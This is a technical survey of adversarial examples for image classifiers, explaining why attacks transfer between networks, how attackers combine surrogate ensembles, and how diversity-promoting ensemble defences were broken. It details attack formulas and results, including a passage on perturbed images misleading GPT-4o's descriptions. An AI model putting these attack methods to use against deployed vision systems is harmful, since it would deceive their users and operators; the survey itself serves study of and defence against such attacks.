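Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile (their term is "non-robust"). An example might be a faint texture common in photographs of cats that an attacker can erase or add without anyone noticing.

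Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, fragile or not. To show that fragile features are real patterns and not accidents of one network, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
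3. They labelled the result "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When the new classes were picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a stricter version, every image of a given class was given the same wrong label. If dogs were labelled as cats, for example, a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call every dog a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations.

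This gives a direct reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on disjoint data. If the faint texture is common in photographs of cats, both halves of any random split will contain it, and a network trained on either half will learn to use it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made on the original network. This is modest support, since they tested only five designs.

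Some adversarial examples do not exploit fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, which fool one network but do not transfer to others. A network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that research should distinguish them from examples that exploit fragile features. If an attacker has access to only one member of an ensemble, bugs are less worrying than the other kind because they fool only that member.

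### Nearby boundaries and shared directions

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. They started from an MNIST test image and moved towards an adversarial example until the attacked network's prediction changed, which took an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64. Another network's boundary lay on average 0.32 nearer or farther along the same line. An attack that goes about a fifth farther than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool both.

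This fits the 2013 table, where transfer went from weak to strong when the changes grew from about 1.7 to 2.8 in ℓ2 distance. The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to any attack, such as toward the nearest test image of another class. Adversarial training of the target widened the average gap between the boundaries only to 0.63, which is too small to stop an attacker who can make changes of up to 5.

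They also estimated how many different directions of attack exist. If a perturbation works whenever the cosine between it and the gradient is at least a, then at most 1/a² working perturbations can be at right angles to one another, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1. A network that fails at a cosine of 0.2 thus has up to 25 independent directions of attack. More directions make it more likely that two networks share some.

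For two fully connected networks and an ℓ2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image on the attacked network, 25 of which also fooled the other network. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15, of which 2 fooled both. Random mixtures of the directions still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time. These experiments compared models of different designs and did not vary the training data, so they do not show how much training on separate data reduces the overlap.

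Two models can also be vulnerable without sharing any weakness. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that their product was negative for 3s and positive for 7s. A linear model can't use a product, so it still relied on the digit itself, while the quadratic model relied on the two pixels. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but none transferred to the other. To fool both, an attacker had to add the two perturbations together, which is easy for someone who knows both models.

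### Newer tests

There is still no agreed explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on disjoint data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others, and an attacker can cause a large error by slightly changing many overlapping features at once. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small artificial models, and found signs of the same effect in an ImageNet classifier, but they did not test transfer.

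Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did. They trained very small networks to pick the class with the most evidence from a list of numbers. In one setting, the networks had to squeeze seven classes through two dimensions, so the class directions had to overlap. Networks with different random starts saw data from the same distribution, and the experiment varied how strongly the classes' evidence was correlated in that distribution:

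| Correlations in the data | Arrangement of class directions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely between networks | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Across all classes | Almost the same in every network | 98% |

The best attack on one of these networks depends only on the angles between its class directions, so two networks with the same angles have the same best attack, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. If the angles differ, a change that pushes one network towards an error may push the other away from it. Attacks therefore transferred between networks trained on the same distribution only if that distribution largely determined how the networks arranged what they learned.

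Networks trained on real photographs seem to have little freedom in how they arrange their class directions. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the pattern of overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across networks. It is less clear how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from these overlaps. The overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well when the network had a two-dimensional bottleneck for its ten classes (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when the bottleneck had ten dimensions (0.16). In networks without such a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the researchers strengthened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but need not cause all of them.

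This changes the fragile-features account more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the images, whereas Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Both groups trace transfer to regularities in the data.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer better than attacks on ordinary ones. This is harder to explain by fragile features, because adversarial training discourages a network from using them. The paper's explanation is that these networks rely on visible parts of objects, which many other models use too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive in similar parts of the image, even across architectures,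 and that attacks transfer more strongly among them. But it found weak transfer from them to ordinary classifiers, so the two papers disagree about how widely such attacks work. Either way, models can share features that are not fragile in the original sense, and attackers can exploit those too.

### Disjoint samples and different distributions

Random halves of MNIST are disjoint samples from the same distribution. Non-IID datasets, such as those of federated clients, come from distributions that differ in the mix of classes or in how the images of each class look. The explanations of transfer lead to different expectations for these two cases.

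A different mix of classes should do little by itself. Consider an ideal classifier, whose probabilities are exactly right for its own data. By Bayes' rule, its margin for "dog" over "cat" on an image x is

log [p(x | dog) / p(x | cat)] + log [p(dog) / p(cat)].

The mix of classes affects only the margin's second term, which does not depend on the image. Changing the mix therefore shifts the decision boundary but leaves the margin's gradient unchanged, so the cosine between the gradients of two members that differ only in their mix is 1.

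Suppose the first member's training data is 90% dogs and 10% cats, and the second member's is the reverse. The second term is then +2.2 for the first member and −2.2 for the second. If the first term is 3 for a certain photograph of a dog, their margins are 5.2 and 0.8. An attack just strong enough to fool the first member also fools the second, but not the other way round. If the ensemble averages scores, its margin is 3, the same as for an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of dogs and cats.

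For real networks, which are not ideal, the argument fails if a class is missing from a network's training data. If a network is trained without images of trucks, its training does not reward features that distinguish trucks from cars. Rare classes cause a milder form of the same problem, because the network has few images from which to learn their features. Extreme differences in class mix may therefore reduce transfer where moderate ones do not, while also lowering clean accuracy somewhat.

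Differences in how each class's images look should matter more. If two hospitals use different scanners, a faint pattern that helps to identify a disease in one hospital's images may be absent from the other's, and a network trained at the second hospital can't learn to rely on it. The fragile-features account therefore predicts less transfer when the two sets of images share fewer such patterns. The superposition account also predicts less transfer if the features that tend to occur together differ between the two datasets, though Stevinson and colleagues did not compare networks trained on different distributions. Nearby boundaries are more a measurement than a cause, but they can be used as a check. If the gap between two members' boundaries stays small compared with the attacker's budget, training on different data has not protected them.

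In the extreme case, two ensemble members use separate subsets of the input features. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack designed for one will not transfer to the other, but they expect an attack on a model that uses all the features to transfer to both. An attacker with such a model could then defeat the whole ensemble without access to any of its members.

Most experiments do not separate these possibilities. The usual Dirichlet split of a dataset changes the mix of classes but not how each class looks, and the mix should matter less. It also gives the members disjoint images. If these members resist transfer better than networks trained on one shared dataset, the cause could be the different mix, the separate images or the smaller training sets. To tell these apart, researchers need a comparison group whose members each train on a random sample of the same size, with no images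 in common.

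## One perturbation against several image classifiers

An attacker without access to a target classifier can collect several surrogates and look for one perturbation that fools them all, hoping it will also fool the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first large study of this approach.

### Five networks, one left out

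They downloaded five networks trained on ImageNet: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two networks of other designs, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 images that all five classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they chose a wrong class for each image by hand, far in meaning from the true one. They left out each network in turn, computed a perturbation on the other four, and tested it on the one left out.

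Let pᵢ(y*) be the probability that network i gives the target class y* for the modified image x′. The attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y*) ) + λ · d(x, x′),

where the weights αᵢ add up to one and d is the distance from the original image. The first term falls as the average probability of the target class rises. In the untargeted version, with y as the true class, it becomes −log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y)).

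The second term is meant to keep the change small, but Liu and colleagues set its weight, λ, to zero. Their optimiser, Adam, started from the original image and stayed near it anyway, so the step size determined the distortion. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

The table compares the four-network attack with the most damaging single-surrogate attack for each target. In the untargeted columns, lower accuracy means a better attack.

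| Network left out | Untargeted: its accuracy, one surrogate | Untargeted: its accuracy, four surrogates | Targeted: success, one surrogate | Targeted: success, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19% | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13% | 1% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 2% | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

Attacks built with one surrogate usually caused some error, but almost never the one the attacker chose. Using four surrogates made targeted attacks practical at the same distortion of about 31. It also made most untargeted attacks more effective, even though their distortion was about 17 instead of 23. Random noise with a distortion of 24 left the networks 67–86% accurate, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the results.

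The targeted attack worked best on the ResNets, probably because the surrogates always included two other ResNets. When VGG-16 or GoogLeNet was the target, none of the surrogates came from its architecture family.

These distortions are large by later standards. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 limits the root mean square to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Much smaller changes, with a root mean square of 1.2 to 1.6, still fooled the network they were computed on, but the other networks classified 84–100% of the perturbed images correctly.

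Liu and colleagues also submitted adversarial images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models and training data they did not know. Most of the untargeted images fooled it. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content and 18% received labels close to the target class. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because its images were more distorted, at about 31 compared with about 24 for VGG-16. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which ones counted as close.

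### Orthogonal gradients, aligned boundaries

Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients on the original images and found that the average cosine between two networks was 0.01 to 0.04. According to the linear account, a perturbation that barely fools one network would have to be 25 to 100 times as long to fool another, which seems to rule out transfer between them.

The networks' decision boundaries, however, looked similar. Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, then plotted where each of five networks still classified it correctly. The five regions had nearly the same outline. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first mistook the fish for an orange. The plot covers only one slice through the space around one image, but Tramèr and colleagues also found boundaries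 close together when they measured them on digits.

When two of the networks both misclassified an image made to fool VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong class 13–40% of the time, even though there were 999 possible wrong classes.

Part of the explanation is that, in so many dimensions, "nearly orthogonal" directions can still be much more aligned than random ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003. The measured cosines were 4 to 16 times as large, so the networks shared a weak but real direction, which a large perturbation can exploit. The single-surrogate perturbations that transferred had about 15 to 19 times the distortion of the small ones that didn't.

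The gradient at the original image is also a poor guide over such distances. If the networks were linear, moving against the attack direction would keep increasing their confidence in the right answer. But in the anemone-fish slice, moving that way also led out of the region where the image is classified correctly, and much sooner than moving in a random direction did. On another image, ResNet-152 switched between wrong and right answers several times as the perturbation grew along VGG-16's gradient.

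Small-scale roughness in the loss may also hide some of the similarity between networks' gradients. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that such roughness makes attacks transfer less well. They improved transfer by averaging the gradient over points near the image, which smooths out the local variation. For example, two networks' gradients might each be the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all three parts at right angles. If the shared part accounts for 2% of each gradient's squared length, the cosine between the gradients is 0.02, even though the networks share a direction of attack.

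Roughness would also explain why the smallest perturbations fail to transfer. In the anemone-fish slice, the region that VGG-16 classified correctly had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. An attack that ends in such a hole fools only VGG-16.

*TRS* (2021) supports this reading with upper and lower bounds on transfer. Low gradient similarity guarantees low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change little over the attacker's range. Measuring orthogonal gradients on unmodified images therefore doesn't show that attacks won't transfer between ensemble members.

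Transfer between two networks can be more successful in one direction than the other. Wu and colleagues found that 59% of the examples made on a DenseNet fooled a VGG network, but only 16% of those made on the VGG network fooled the DenseNet. Cosines and distances between boundaries can't explain this difference, because they are the same in both directions. Differences in margin can produce it, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats.

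### Averaging probabilities, scores or losses

Liu and colleagues' attack averages the surrogates' probabilities. An attacker can also average their scores or their losses. All three methods are meant to fool every surrogate, but they differ in how much each surrogate influences the perturbation.

Let pᵢ now be the probability that surrogate i gives the true class, and let p̄ = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ. Since ∇pᵢ = pᵢ∇log pᵢ,

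∇log p̄ = (Σᵢ αᵢ∇pᵢ) / p̄ = Σᵢ (αᵢpᵢ / p̄) ∇log pᵢ.

With equal αᵢ, the weight on each surrogate's log-probability gradient is proportional to that surrogate's confidence in the true class. Once a surrogate is fooled, it has almost no influence on the attack, so the attack does little to push the example further past that surrogate's decision boundary. This is a disadvantage for transfer, because examples that barely fool a surrogate are the least likely to fool other models.

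A surrogate that is almost certain of the right answer also has little influence. With two classes, ∇log pᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)∇mᵢ, where mᵢ is the margin, so the weight on the margin's gradient is proportional to αᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This weight is close to zero when pᵢ is near 0 or 1, and the surrogate is then called saturated.

If the attacker averages losses instead, the weight is αᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so fooled surrogates keep their influence and confident ones still lose theirs. If the attacker averages scores, every surrogate's margin gradient has weight αᵢ, however confident the surrogate is. For three surrogates with equal αᵢ, the shares are:

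| What the attacker averages | Surrogate at 0.999 | Surrogate at 0.5 | Surrogate at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| Losses | 0.1% | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| Scores | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In a targeted attack on averaged probabilities, the weight on each surrogate's gradient depends on that surrogate's confidence in the target class, so the surrogates that resist most have the least influence. Liu and colleagues found that some surrogates did resist, including GoogLeNet, which classified only 63–77% of the images as the target class even though the attack had optimised them partly against it. The weights can't fully explain this, though, because Liu and colleagues computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the four together. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, which offsets much of the difference in weight.

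*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares the three options on four ImageNet networks, again leaving out one at a time, with a budget of 16/255. The figures are success rates on the network left out:

| Network left out | Scores | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
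| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging scores was best every time, as the weights would suggest, but this choice mattered less than the momentum in the paper's title. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one, which steadies the direction and helps the attack escape holes like the one in VGG-16's region. When scores were averaged, momentum raised the success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points. This combination won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

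### The Common Weakness attack

Averaging treats a perturbation as good if it fools the surrogates, however narrowly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, asked which of the perturbations that fool the surrogates are most likely to fool other models too. Their argument uses the attacker's loss Lᵢ, which is low when the attack on model i succeeds:

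1. Let qᵢ be the local minimum of Lᵢ nearest to the modified image x, and let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives there, which measures how sharply the loss curves.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so near qᵢ the loss is roughly Lᵢ(qᵢ) + ½(x − qᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − qᵢ).
3. The attacker wants this to be low on average over all the models the attack might meet. Chen and colleagues assume that Lᵢ(qᵢ) leaves little room for improvement, so they concentrate on the second term.
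4. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated, the average of (x − qᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − qᵢ) is at most the average size of Hᵢ times the average squared distance from x to qᵢ.

A good perturbation should therefore lie in a flat region of the loss, close to every surrogate's minimum. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness. Their attack searches for one by repeating three stages. It first takes a small step that makes the attack worse, so that the later stages start from a nearby unfavourable point. It then takes a small step against each surrogate in turn. Finally, it uses the total displacement, with momentum, as the direction of the real step.

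Visiting the surrogates in turn favours places where their gradients agree. Suppose there are two, with gradients g₁ and g₂. After a step of size β against g₁, the second gradient has changed to about g₂ − βH₂g₁. Averaged over both orders, the displacement is

−β(g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first term is the ordinary step on the average loss, and the second moves the image towards points where the two gradients have a larger dot product. Chen and colleagues normalise each gradient first, so their attack favours a high cosine similarity between the gradients instead.

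The theorem linking agreement between the surrogates' gradients to closeness to their minima can't hold throughout an attack. Under the theorem, the average squared distance to the minima is at most a negative constant times the sum of the dot products between gradients. If the gradients agreed, this bound would be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. The inequality makes sense where the gradients add up to zero, as at a minimum of the average loss.

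Chen and colleagues ran the attack with six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, and tested it against 31 other models on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Against state-of-the-art defences, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of the momentum attack on averaged scores. The gain was especially clear for adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues think this is because the attack could use the two robust surrogates even though four ordinary ResNets outnumbered them.

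The advantage disappeared with a different set of surrogates. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran eight ensemble attacks on the same four convolutional networks, all with ordinary training. They then tested the attacks on nine other targets, made up of five defences and four transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Across the nine targets, plain averaging succeeded on an average of 52% of images and the Common Weakness attack on 43%. The best method reached 63%. It fine-tunes a surrogate once and uses the result to generate many slightly different versions of it.

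Wang and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that attacks which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. Of the four attacks they cite, one beat plain averaging by 0.3 points overall and the other three did worse. An attacker may therefore gain more from a better set of surrogates than from a cleverer way of combining them.

### Splitting the error

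In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain which surrogate models an attacker should choose. They assume that the surrogates and the target are drawn from the same distribution of models. They define an adversarial example's transferability error as the highest average loss that any permitted example could reach over that distribution, minus the example's own average loss.

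If f is a model's output, y the correct value and the loss is (f − y)², the average loss splits into two parts:

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + Var(f).

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability, which is the loss of the average model, and the second part diversity, which is the disagreement between models. The transferability error equals a constant minus the sum of the two, so increasing either one reduces the error.

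A lower error in this sense doesn't always mean that more models are fooled. Let the correct value be +1, and count a model as fooled if its output is negative. If every model outputs −0.5, all are fooled and the average loss is 2.25. If half output −2 and half output +1, the average output is the same and the loss doubles to 4.5, but only half the models are fooled.

The diversity part was also small in their experiments. They trained 54 small networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and used them as surrogates to attack a separate ResNet. During an attack, diversity was about a tenth the size of the loss. Success rose steadily as they added surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. This happened even though diversity sometimes fell on CIFAR-10, where it was about a hundredth the size of vulnerability.

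A second theorem sets an upper limit on the transferability error. The limit shrinks as the number of surrogates grows, and it is lower when the surrogates' parameters depend less on one another, so near-copies help less than the same number of unrelated models. The limit is also lower for simpler surrogates, but simplicity can conflict with diversity.

### Success and the number of surrogates

To measure the effect of numbers, Chuan Liu, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks with up to 64 surrogates of many designs and a budget of 8/255. They tested seven models outside the set, on 100 images and five target classes. The success rate followed

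success ≈ α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target. Each doubling of T thus added about the same number of percentage points. The pattern has to end before 100%, and untargeted attacks get there so quickly that the researchers cut the budget to 2/255 to see it at all. Defended models followed it too. With many ordinary surrogates, success rose by more than 20 points against adversarially trained models and by more than 30 against DiffPure, which cleans images before classifying them.

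The straight-line pattern appeared only with attacks designed to reconcile the surrogates' gradients, such as the Common Weakness attack. With many surrogates, the ordinary momentum attack stalled because the gradients cancelled almost completely, although its success still grew somewhat with T. This may be why the Common Weakness attack helped here but not in Wang and colleagues' test, which used only four surrogates.

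Chuan Liu and colleagues later ran an experiment similar to the Clarifai one on commercial chatbots. They used 12 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as surrogates and tried to make each photograph resemble one of a chosen object. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the chosen object for 52% of images when the object was a car and 99% when it was a cat. At 8/255, these figures were 22% and 58%.

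An attacker with many surrogates doesn't need to run all of them at every step. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) selects as few as one CLIP model per step from a large pool to build a single perturbation that works on many images. The perturbations transferred better as the pool grew, even though the number of models per step stayed small.

A large pool of surrogates is even more useful when the attacker can query the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) adjusts the weight given to each surrogate after each query. Targeted attacks succeeded more often with 10 surrogates than with 4, and with 20 they succeeded almost every time within 50 queries.

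### Diverse surrogates and diverse targets

Diversity among the models helps an attacker who is choosing surrogates, but hinders one who has to fool a known ensemble. In the linear account, both effects depend on the length of the average gradient ḡ. If every model has margin m and a gradient of length 1, an attacker who knows the ensemble needs a perturbation of length m/‖ḡ‖. Diverse members make ‖ḡ‖ small, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

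Now suppose that the attacker uses the same models as surrogates for an outside target, whose gradient has cosine c with each of theirs:

1. The attacker moves a distance L against ḡ, in the direction −ḡ/‖ḡ‖.
2. The target's gradient has dot product c with every surrogate's gradient, and so also with their average ḡ.
3. The target's margin therefore falls by L · c/‖ḡ‖.
4. To fool the target, the attacker needs L = m‖ḡ‖/c.

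The length of ḡ now multiplies the cost instead of dividing it. What cancels in the average is whatever the surrogates don't share, and the target doesn't share it either. Spending less of the budget on it leaves more for the common direction. With four models and c = 0.3, the required lengths are:

| Cosine between the four models | Attacking their average directly | Using them against an outside target |
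|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00m | 3.33m |
| 0.5 | 1.26m | 2.64m |
| 0.3 | 1.45m | 2.30m |

The formula also fits the diminishing returns from extra surrogates. If every pair of models, including the target, has a cosine of 0.02, as some of Liu and colleagues' networks did, an attack needs a perturbation of 50m with one surrogate, 26m with four and 9.4m with 64. No number of surrogates can bring it below 7.1m. The perturbation needed to defeat an averaging ensemble whose members are all known rises toward the same 7.1m as members are added.

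Some attackers now choose surrogates this way. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which attacks object detectors, starts with the two candidate models whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest cosine similarity with any model already chosen is lowest.

This rule leaves out c, the similarity to the target. A surrogate that has nothing in common with the target wastes part of the budget. Very different surrogates can also be hard to combine. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that the gradients of convolutional networks and transformers differ so much that existing ensemble attacks transfer poorly between the two. The paper's attack separates the gradient in the areas a network attends to from the gradient elsewhere,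 then merges them. Its success rate was 9.6 and 15.0 percentage points higher than those of two leading methods.

If the outside target is itself an averaging ensemble, the formula doesn't depend on how much its members differ from one another. When every surrogate has cosine c with every member, the perturbation lowers each member's margin equally, so the average margin falls by the same amount. To stop attacks from surrogates, designers therefore have to make the members differ from the models an attacker can obtain, and making them differ from one another may not achieve that.

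## Ensembles designed to be diverse, tested by attackers who know them

Designers can train the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, hoping that no small perturbation will fool enough of them to change the ensemble's prediction. Several such ensembles looked robust in their designers' tests, but stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to almost nothing.

### Ten networks with different random starts

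Early hopes rested on ordinary ensembles. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same design from different random starts and averaged their probabilities. They assumed that the attacker had every member's parameters. One version of their attack followed the gradient of a single member's loss, and the other followed the average of all ten gradients. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the one-step attack had a budget of 0.03 and the eight-step attack a budget of 0.02. The table shows accuracy under attack:

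| Attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| Eight steps | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

The ensemble was also more accurate than a single network on unmodified images (84% compared with 80%), which is unusual for a defence.

In the second row, the eight-step attack did less damage using all ten members than using a single member. This should have been a warning about the attack, because using more members ought to make it stronger. Strauss and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the members' gradients pulled towards different solutions and blocked one another. The attack's eight steps of 0.0025 also add up to exactly the budget of 0.02, so a pixel whose direction reversed even once could not reach the edge of the budget. Averaging the members' losses may have weakened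 the attack further, because members that are already fooled then keep most of the influence over the perturbation.

Later tests support this suspicion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, attacked ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight small CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. The ensembles kept between 1.1% and 2.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, half the earlier one, and none at 0.02. The networks differed in design from those of Strauss and colleagues, but they were more accurate on clean images, and the design is unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to zero.

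### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already asked whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew how each worked.

One such ensemble classifies handwritten digits using one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists that each recognise only some of them. Each digit has two specialists, one covering the digits that attacks most often confuse it with and the other covering the rest. If the networks disagree, the system can treat the image as suspicious. The attacker picked a wrong digit at random and searched for the smallest change that would make every network that recognises that digit output it. Each pair of specialists divides the ten digits between them, so the attacker had to fool one specialist from each pair and the general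 network, or 11 of the 21 networks. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 2.50, which was 81% more than an undefended network required.

Some of that 81% may not be due to the ensemble. The implied figure for the undefended network, 1.38, matches the one He and colleagues report for untargeted attacks, and forcing a particular wrong answer generally takes a larger change than forcing any wrong answer.

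Another ensemble combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately to recognise adversarial images. The system rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the attacker has to fool the classifier and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average distortion needed for a successful attack from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18. The distortion was about 60% larger but still invisible to people.

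Attacks on one detector often worked on another, but how often depended on which detector they targeted. Images made to evade either of the two neural-network detectors also evaded the third and weakest detector, a statistical test on the classifier's last hidden layer, 92–96% of the time. Images made to evade the statistical test evaded the other two only 18–21% of the time.

He et al. conclude that a combination is hardly stronger than its strongest component. Their two percentages don't test this directly, because both compare the combination with no defence. The best evidence comes from the remaining combination, feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the answers differ too much. On digits, fooling the combination required 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10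 it required less (0.60 compared with 0.95), but the combination can't really be weaker, because an image that gets past it should nearly always fool the classifier on the reduced-colour copy too. The attack on colour reduction alone had evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

None of these ensembles was trained with a method that rewarded members for being different. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method, called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It made members disagree only about the wrong classes, so that every member would stay accurate.

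For a training image, take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale them into a vector of length 1. Let M be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The diversity of the ensemble on that image is det(MᵀM), the squared volume that the vectors span. With two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors, so it is 0 if they rate the wrong classes identically and 1 if they never give probability to the same wrong class. Training minimises

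Σₖ −log pₖ(y) − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(MᵀM),

where pₖ(y) is member k's probability for the correct class and H(p̄) is the entropy of the average prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out.

The entropy term is necessary because the diversity term ignores how much probability the wrong classes get in total. Without the entropy term, the ideal solution is for every member to give the correct class all the probability. With both terms, the ideal members of a three-member ensemble with ten classes divide the nine wrong classes into three groups of three. For a photograph of a dog, one member might spread the rest of its probability over "car", "frog" and "ship", while the other two each take three of the remaining six classes.

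Pang and colleagues also derived a formula for the ideal confidence. At the settings they used for three members (α = 2, β = 0.5), the formula gives the correct class a probability of only about 59%, so ADP makes an ensemble much less confident as well as more diverse.

In a white-box test on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 0.01, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. Most of the gain came from the entropy term, which alone raised accuracy to 43.2%. That term lowers confidence but also increased diversity indirectly, so this comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

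The whole gain depended on a weak attack. In the study that broke thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the test had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They also found it odd that PGD, which starts from a random point, had often done less damage than the same attack started from the original image. The step size probably explains this, because a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range has to move by twice the budget to reach the other end, and ten steps cover only half that distance.

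They took the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the budget at 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with the different attack | 0% |

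The other attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original until the change fits the budget. No step in the sequence exploits a feature specific to ADP. Running a standard attack properly removed about four fifths of the reported accuracy.

### Gradient masking

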